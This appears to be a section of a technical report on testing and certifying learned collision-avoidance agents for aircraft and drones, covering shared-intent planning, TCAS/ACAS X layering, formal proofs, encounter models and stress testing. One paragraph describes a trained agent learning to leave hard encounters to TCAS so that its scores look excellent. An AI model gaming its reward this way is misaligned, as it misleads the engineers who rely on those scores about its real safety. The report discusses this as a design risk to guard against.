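If an aircraft broadcasts where it is going, its neighbours don't have to guess. Designers of many learned agents already assume that aircraft share their current state, as Sharifi and colleagues do for the two delivery fleets. An aircraft that shares its intent also gives its planned positions for the next several minutes.

Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026), in *Plan-and-Avoid*, built a planner that relies on such shared trajectories. It is not a learned agent. One aircraft declares a priority trajectory that it needs to keep, in their tests because it has lost its engine and is gliding to a landing site. The planner first looks for a landing path with few conflicts, then changes the plans of the other aircraft wherever conflicts remain. It prefers the least disruptive change that works:

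1. Hold an aircraft on the ground if it hasn't taken off.
2. Change its speed.
3. Change its altitude.
4. Lengthen part of its route.
5. Divert it to a holding point.

A change must also not increase the affected aircraft's total or peak risk with the rest of the traffic. This guards against secondary conflicts.

Tekaslan and colleagues simulated more than 900 forced landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. The planner found a feasible advisory for each of the 575 conflicts that remained after it chose the landing paths. In the slowest case, planning the landing, calculating the advisories and exchanging messages took 5.7 seconds, including 1 second for the data link.

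The clearest gain is time, since advisories for airborne aircraft began on average 264 seconds before the predicted conflict, and speed changes began 380 seconds before. In 157 of the 575 cases, the planner held an aircraft that was still on the ground. Extrapolating current motion could not have predicted these conflicts, because the other aircraft hadn't taken off yet. Some short-notice emergencies still left little time, and the shortest lead time was 7.7 seconds.

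Tekaslan and colleagues' method of choosing a landing path produced more conflict-free landings than a simpler geometric one (60% against 50.4%). Both methods had the other aircraft's trajectories, so the tests don't measure how much safer sharing trajectories makes the traffic. Measuring that would take a third planner that predicts the traffic from current positions and speeds alone.

The planner has to assume that the other aircraft follow their announced trajectories, can receive an advisory over the data link, and will follow it. It allows for position errors and for the gliding aircraft running early or late. Five minutes along its path, for example, the glider may be off schedule by about 17 seconds in either direction. The planner makes no similar allowance for an aircraft that does not follow an advisory. If aircraft did not follow 5% of the advisories, about 29 of the 575 conflicts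 would remain, and an aircraft without an engine could do little to resolve them.

One refusal could also affect other aircraft. After each advisory, the planner replaces that aircraft's old trajectory with the new one before it resolves the next conflict. If the aircraft stays on its old path, later advisories may send others into airspace that the planner treats as empty. Tekaslan and colleagues say their approach doesn't support non-cooperative traffic, and they keep a detect-and-avoid system underneath it.

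A fixed precedence rule needs less information than a full trajectory. For example, the aircraft with the lower identification number could go first at every merge, so neither aircraft would have to guess which one should give way. But this makes one aircraft solely responsible for avoiding a collision. If the drone that should yield at the merge doesn't, the two collide, whereas if both are supposed to change speed and only one does, they still stay 95 m apart.

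An agent trained under a priority rule needs episodes in which the intruder doesn't yield, or it will learn to assume that aircraft required to yield always do. Implicit coordination depends less on the other aircraft, but the two aircraft still have to agree on which side to pass.

### Keeping an independent layer underneath

Even with all these remedies, the agent will misjudge some intruders. Katz and colleagues say that collision avoidance logic from deep reinforcement learning is often brittle and needs careful tuning, which is a good reason to keep TCAS or ACAS X as an independent last layer. If the agent lets 100 encounters develop that would become NMACs without TCAS, and TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of 8, about 12 or 13 will still become NMACs.

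This calculation assumes that the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that half of the agent's 100 failures involve intruders without a transponder. TCAS can't issue a resolution advisory against these, so all 50 remain. It reduces the other 50 to about 6, which leaves 56 in total, an improvement by a factor of 1.8 instead of 8. The layer underneath helps much more if it has a different source of information, such as radar or a camera, both of which ACAS X can use.

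The layers may also work against each other. TCAS extrapolates the current motion without using the agent's plan. Suppose the agent directs an air taxi to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and level off at 1,300 feet above the ground, 300 feet below an aircraft about to pass overhead. Three seconds before the air taxi levels off, its climb would take it to the other aircraft's altitude in 15 seconds, the RA threshold at this height. TCAS may therefore issue an RA even though the agent's plan is safe. If the agent often plans close passes like this, pilots will receive many unnecessary alerts and may start to ignore them.

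Training can also create the opposite problem. If the simulated aircraft carry TCAS and the reward penalises only NMACs, the agent can learn to leave difficult encounters to TCAS instead of manoeuvring. Its scores would look excellent, but the agent and TCAS would no longer be independent layers of protection. Penalising every RA would discourage this. Leaving TCAS out of training altogether also has a drawback, because the agent then never experiences situations in which an aircraft has just followed an RA.

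*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) tested a safety filter with simulated air taxis. The filter sat beneath the learned policy and prevented dangerous actions. With it active, none of the nine training methods led to a safety violation unless a training episode started in an unsafe state. Policies that had also trained with the filter did better on every measure than those trained without it. Gradually introducing the safety part of the reward made the policies less conservative.

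This is evidence for training an agent together with the layer that will operate beneath it. But the researchers designed the filter and the policy to work together, whereas TCAS and ACAS X predate learned tactical agents. They also issue advisories that a pilot may or may not follow. How often these systems would interfere with a learned agent is unknown, and finding out would take simulations with both layers running.

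*Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016) describes a design in which an optimised policy only adjusts the parameters of a fixed resolution logic that engineers already trust. That logic chooses the manoeuvre, so the two systems do not compete. This limits the harm the policy can do, but also the manoeuvres it can discover. The initial study assumed that the intruder flies at a constant speed and never reacts to the ownship, so it left out encounters between two equipped aircraft.

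### Proving safety against a manoeuvring intruder

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many intruder manoeuvres within stated limits, whereas training and simulation can cover only a finite number. Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead treats the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently.

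In the basic version, the system issues an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and the ownship's pilot chooses a vertical acceleration. The intruder then chooses an acceleration between $-c$ and $c$, and may change it any number of times before the ownship can respond. The ownship wins if the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Cleaveland and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the ownship has a winning strategy from certain starting positions.

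The strategy is simple. Let $a_{lo}$ be the minimum acceleration that the advisory requires, normally a quarter of *g*. The ownship accelerates at $a_{lo} + c$ in the advised direction. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction as hard as it can, the difference between them is

$$(a_{lo} + c) - c = a_{lo}$$

so the aircraft separate at least as fast as they would if the intruder flew straight and the ownship accelerated at $a_{lo}$. The ownship therefore has to be able to accelerate at $a_{lo} + c$ or more.

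The starting positions from which this works form the safe region. If $v$ is the current difference in vertical speed and $v_{lo}$ the required one, an upward advisory adds at least the following vertical separation after time $t$:

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{2}a_{lo}t^2 + vt & \text{before the required speed is reached} \\ v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

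Suppose two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude fly towards each other at a combined speed of 900 knots. If the ownship accelerates to a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute relative to the intruder, it needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above it. The advisory is safe if the aircraft are more than about 1.5 nautical miles apart when the manoeuvre begins. But the formula assumes the manoeuvre has already begun, while the ACAS X specification allows the pilot 5 seconds to react. Adding those 5 seconds increases the required distance to about 2.7 nautical miles.

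A separate proof lets the intruder vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum, which covers some changes of speed and direction, but not an intruder that turns around and chases the ownship. The intruder can't vary its vertical speed in this proof, so neither proof covers an intruder that turns and climbs at once.

An advisory that has to be safe forever must often be strong and come early, and pilots may start to ignore a system that alerts them too often. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore also proved results for sequences of advisories, where each advisory has to be safe only for a short time, as long as another can then keep the ownship safe. This is closer to how ACAS X works, but the proof for a vertically manoeuvring intruder grew from 196 steps to 2,782, and the time to check it rose from 35 seconds to about 23 minutes. The proof doesn't cover horizontal manoeuvres.

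The sequence proof also places a tighter limit on the intruder. The ownship's maximum acceleration under an advisory must exceed $a_{lo} + 2c$. With the usual values of half of *g* for the maximum and a quarter of *g* for $a_{lo}$, $c$ must be less than an eighth of *g*. A pilot who follows an ordinary TCAS advisory accelerates at a quarter of *g*, twice this limit. The proof therefore excludes some normal manoeuvres as well as wildly flown intruders, unless the ownship can accelerate harder than usual.

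The models also track only the difference between the two aircraft's vertical speeds, so they don't limit the ownship's climb rate. In the basic strategy, an ownship that has reached the required relative speed keeps accelerating at $c$ to guard against the intruder. With $c$ at an eighth of *g*, this adds about 3,600 feet per minute in 15 seconds, which an airliner at cruising altitude can't sustain. For a guarantee to hold in practice, the models would have to include the ownship's climb limits.

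The proofs do not cover some of the intruders that are difficult for learned agents. They require the ownship to know $c$, which Cleaveland and colleagues consider reasonable when it knows the intruder's aircraft type. But it may not know the type of a non-transmitting drone, and a quadrotor may be able to accelerate harder than an airliner. The models also contain only two aircraft. With several intruders, a manoeuvre that wins the game against one may lose the game against another.

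The theorems apply to safe regions in a model, not to every advisory that ACAS X gives. Checking its whole table would involve at least half a trillion cases, because the table has more than 29 million regions between stored values. The guarantee covers an advisory only if it falls within the safe region and the encounter satisfies the assumptions.

The same idea could protect a learned agent without requiring a proof about its neural network. A shield would check each action the agent proposes and replace any that falls outside the safe region. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* combines this kind of check with inference about the intruder. But an agent that changes only speed would need different safe regions, since those for ACAS X rely on climbing and descending.

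How restrictive such a shield is depends largely on $c$. A larger value covers more intruders but rules out more of the agent's actions. In the models of Cleaveland and colleagues, the ownship can use a smaller estimate and raise it if the intruder accelerates harder, agree on a limit with the intruder, or announce a limit that the intruder must respect. An agent could therefore use inference or shared intent to avoid assuming the worst case in every encounter. However, the winning strategies they proved all use the worst-case value of $c$. With a smaller estimate, the ownship may learn that the estimate was too low only after it has left the region where the larger value would have kept it safe.

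## How can an agent be tested against behaviour nobody can list in advance?

A proof covers only the intruder manoeuvres its assumptions allow, and no designer can list everything a real pilot or another company's software might do. Testers can instead draw intruders at random from a statistical model of real traffic, or have a program search for the ones that defeat the system. Both methods produce combinations nobody thought of, but only from behaviour the simulator can represent.

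### From radar tracks to random encounters

An encounter model gives the probabilities of the different ways two aircraft may fly when they come close. Engineers draw millions of random encounters from it and simulate each one with and without the system to calculate the risk ratio. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, trace these models back to 1984, when the research organisation MITRE built one using data from 12 radar sites. Aircraft in that model could manoeuvre only vertically.

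The same Lincoln Laboratory team built a much larger US model from nine months of data from more than 120 radars. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, describe the process:

1. Merge the reports from different radars into one track per aircraft.
2. Find pairs of aircraft that came close enough to concern a collision avoidance system, leaving out formation flights and approaches to parallel runways.
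3. Calculate each aircraft's speed, turn rate and climb rate, and sort the values into bins.
4. Count how often the values occur together, and turn the counts into probabilities.

Counting every possible combination would take far too much data. One of the team's models would have needed about 7.7 million probabilities if every variable had depended on every other. A Bayesian network keeps only the dependencies that the data support, which reduced the number to 9,296. In that network, an aircraft's next turn rate depends on its current turn rate, its next climb rate, its altitude and the class of airspace. One network sets up the encounter, and another updates the aircraft's motion every second. A typical encounter runs from 40 seconds before closest approach to 10 seconds after.

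A correlated model covers encounters between aircraft that both have transponders, with at least one in contact with a controller. The controller may already have told one of them to turn because of the other, so the model samples the two paths jointly. An uncorrelated model covers encounters without a controller, where both pilots fly by eye or at least one aircraft has no transponder. It samples the two paths separately and then combines them.

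Aircraft without transponders are hard to model because radar reflections from them don't show altitude. Modellers instead use data from aircraft whose transponders send the code 1200, which US pilots use when they fly by eye without a controller's help. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that this substitute doesn't work for most balloons, gliders and ultralights. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, compared the radar model with newer ones built from ADS-B broadcasts. Accelerations, climb rates and turn rates overlapped by 90% to 99% for single-engine aeroplanes, so they assume that the newer models can also represent aeroplanes without transponders. The assumption is reasonable, but every aircraft in the comparison was transmitting, so the overlap is only indirect evidence of how aircraft without transponders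 climb and descend.

### When the simulated intruder doesn't react

These models describe flight without avoidance manoeuvres. Unless the tester adds a collision avoidance system or a pilot who watches for traffic, the intruder follows its path whatever the ownship does. This is a useful test for an agent that trained with copies of itself, because it has never encountered such an intruder.

It is a poor test of what happens when the intruder does react. Suppose the ownship moves 160 m sideways to pass an oncoming intruder at the same altitude, just outside the 500-foot (152 m) threshold for an NMAC. This always works against the simulated intruder. Now suppose real pilots see the ownship late and move 50 m sideways, half away from the ownship and half to the same side as it. The average separation is still 160 m, but half of the encounters end in an NMAC at 110 m.

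The recordings also contain some avoidance manoeuvres, which the model treats as ordinary flying. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not tell from the radar data which aircraft were following TCAS advisories, and some pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and were avoiding it themselves. A simulated intruder may therefore swerve in ways unrelated to the ownship. The researchers didn't expect TCAS to bias the model much, partly because US crews responded to it relatively rarely.

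To add a realistic reaction, a tester needs to know how often the intruder's pilot would see the ownship. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2025) reports on FAA-sponsored flight tests of how well pilots see other aircraft, which could help set that probability. The tester would have to model separately which way the pilot then turns.

Learned agents also need longer encounters. The correlated model starts after the aircraft have lost standard separation, and an agent that decides every 12 seconds gets at most four decisions in the last 40 seconds. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger collision avoidance may not suit a system that tries to stay well clear. Uncorrelated models are easier to extend. Underhill and Weinert generated 180-second paths, which match the three minutes of tactical separation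 in the NASA framework for drones. But the aircraft in the data were almost all crewed, so a tester who wants drone intruders has to change how the simulated aircraft fly.

### A second learner that looks for collisions

Random encounters rarely defeat a good system, so most of the computing time goes into uneventful flights. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a second learner that controls the random events in the simulator, such as a pilot's next turn, while the system under test runs unchanged. The learner's total reward for one simulated encounter is

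$$G = \sum_t \log p_t + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if an NMAC occurs} \\ -d & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where $p_t$ is the likelihood of the events at step $t$, $R_E$ is a bonus for an NMAC and $d$ is the distance at the closest approach. The term $-d$ rewards near misses, which guides the search before it has found any NMAC. The sum of logarithms makes it look for *likely* failures. Suppose one path to an NMAC needs a violent swerve with a probability of 0.001, and another needs three ordinary turns with a probability of 0.2 each. The swerve adds −6.9 to the reward and the three turns add −4.8, so the learner chooses the turns. Without this term, it could simply fly the intruder into the ownship.

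Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no resolution advisory (RA), and it still controlled their turns and speed changes when they had one. It found a near mid-air collision (NMAC, under 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three.

The search looked for the worst outcome from each position, so these percentages are not failure rates. In almost 6 million encounters from the same Lincoln Laboratory model, a later prototype had an NMAC probability of about 1 in 5,700.

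Pilot response was among the causes of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The simulated pilots took 5 seconds to react to a first resolution advisory (RA) and 3 seconds to react to later ones. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those 5 seconds, so a pilot who had been above the intruder began to climb from below it. ACAS X reversed the RA, but the pilot's delay in following the reversal left too little time. In other encounters, a pilot flew against the RA for 5 seconds before complying. ACAS X resolved most of these, and the pilot's initial manoeuvre usually had to be very aggressive to cause an NMAC.

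But Lee and colleagues assumed that every pilot would comply perfectly after a fixed delay, an assumption they took from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation. Refusing an RA therefore had a probability of zero, and the search could never find an NMAC that depended on a refusal. The results don't show how ACAS X performs when a crew keeps flying the wrong way.

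With three aircraft, the search found a coordination failure in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same climb-rate instruction, so they approached one another without gaining vertical separation. A two-aircraft test could not have found this problem, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs. The problem is rare, and the ACAS X team already knew about it.

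Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters that end in an NMAC with one system but not the other. In equally large searches, they found 28 NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Several NMACs can come from the same starting position, so the number of starting positions is a fairer comparison. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

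This method would suit learned agents. A tester could run the same agent in both simulators, one with a compliant intruder and the other with a non-compliant one. The search would then look for encounters that the agent can resolve only when the intruder complies. Refusals, delays and contrary manoeuvres would each need a probability above zero. EUROCONTROL's compliance figures are a starting point for estimating these probabilities for airline crews, but there are no such figures for drones that follow a learned agent's speed advice.

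### A test plan for a learned agent

Published tests of learned agents are usually much narrower. In *AAM-Gym*, Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 100 hours to keep air taxis apart and counted any pass within 150 m as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Their risk ratio compared NMACs in traffic where every aircraft ran the agent with NMACs in traffic where none did. The best agent's ratio was 0.011 in the scenario it had trained on and 0.49, about 45 times as high, in a larger one it had never seen. Only the traffic scenario was new, and the study didn't test new kinds of neighbouring aircraft.

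A fuller plan would start by varying the share of other aircraft that take no part in the resolution, for example in steps of 25% from 0 to 100%. At 100%, only the ownship runs the agent. The results should separate pairs with two agents, one agent and none. When there are many aircraft and half of them run the agent, about a quarter of all pairs have no agent, and including those pairs in the total would count NMACs against the agent that it could not have prevented.

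At each share of non-compliant aircraft, the tester would then vary whether those aircraft ignore the advisory, follow it 12, 24 or 48 seconds late, or do the opposite. The tester needs to count NMACs separately for each behaviour.

The last part is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs meet each other. In the table below, policies A, B and C come from the same code with different random starting weights. **All the numbers are invented**, and each cell shows the number of NMACs in 10,000 encounters.

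| Ownship | Intruder A | Intruder B | Intruder C | Intruder holds its speed | Intruder does the opposite of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 400 | 150 | 900 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 380 | 140 | 850 |
| C | 400 | 380 | 11 | 30 | 300 |

Most papers report the scores on the diagonal, and by those the three policies are equally good. A and B also work well together, so they have probably learned the same tie-break. C has about 35 times as many NMACs with either of them as with a copy of itself. Since C copes well with an intruder that holds its speed, the likely cause is a conflicting tie-break. For A, meeting C is more dangerous than meeting an aircraft that does nothing.

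If the developers had trained only A and B, they would have missed the problem. Suppose one training run in three learns C's tie-break. Two runs would then learn the same tie-break 56% of the time, but five runs would all learn the same one only 14% of the time. Five policies give ten pairings, which is few enough to simulate. The policies would still share a reward and a decision interval, so the table should also have columns for rule-based aircraft and, if possible, another company's agent.

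### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent gets through $n$ independent encounters without an NMAC. If the true probability of an NMAC is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters without a failure, the number of evaluation episodes Sharifi and colleagues report for their two fleets, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1%. Each cell of the test plan would need about 17,000 such encounters to exclude a rate above 1 in 5,700, and 3 billion to exclude a rate above one in a billion.

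The encounters also have to be independent. In the *AAM-Gym* study, one agent had a risk ratio of 0.4706 with a standard deviation of zero over 100 evaluation runs. The runs were probably identical, and so no more informative than a single run, because the traffic scenario was fixed and this type of agent normally takes the action with the highest score.

Training runs are a separate sample. If an agent copes with five separately trained partners, the limit on the share of such partners that would defeat it is 45%, however many encounters it flew with each. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

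Importance sampling can reduce the computing time. Testers simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then, as Katz and colleagues explain, reweight the results to remove the bias. Suppose 1% of real pilots do the opposite of their advice, and a tester raises this to 50% in a set of 1,000 encounters. Each NMAC with one of these pilots then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If there are 20 such NMACs and none with other pilots, the estimated NMAC rate is 0.04%. But from 500 encounters with other pilots and no NMACs, the tester can rule out only rates above 0.6% for those pilots, which is 15 times the estimate. The tester still needs many ordinary encounters, and an error in the assumed 1% carries over into the result.

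### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish minimum performance standards for collision avoidance systems. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, use these standards to approve equipment. According to Katz and colleagues, the standards for TCAS and ACAS X also prescribe the decision logic, as pseudocode or program code. ACAS X units from different manufacturers therefore use the same decision logic. If companies instead train their own agents, a performance standard would need something like the cross-play table to check that the agents are compatible with each other.

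Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes that consider the broader system around them. For a resolution agent, that system includes the other aircraft.

The ASTM F3442 standard covers detect-and-avoid performance for smaller drones. Underhill and Weinert recommend testing against it with models of both cooperative and non-cooperative crewed aircraft, and meeting the requirements for each model separately. But "non-cooperative" here means without a transponder. The intruders in the recommended models don't react to the drone, and none of them receives an advisory and then follows it late or does the opposite.

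Approval also involves real flights. The developers of the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters, all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart. Even if the encounters had been independent and random, 279 without an NMAC would have ruled out only NMAC rates above about 1.1%, so the flights were mainly useful for checking the simulator and finding problems with the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations then led to further changes.

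Monitoring continues after approval. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an RA, and researchers can compare these reports with radar tracks to see what the crews did. A learned agent could similarly record each instruction and the aircraft's response. Testers could then add any new kind of non-compliance to the simulator, such as when crews heard "Adjust vertical speed" and climbed faster.
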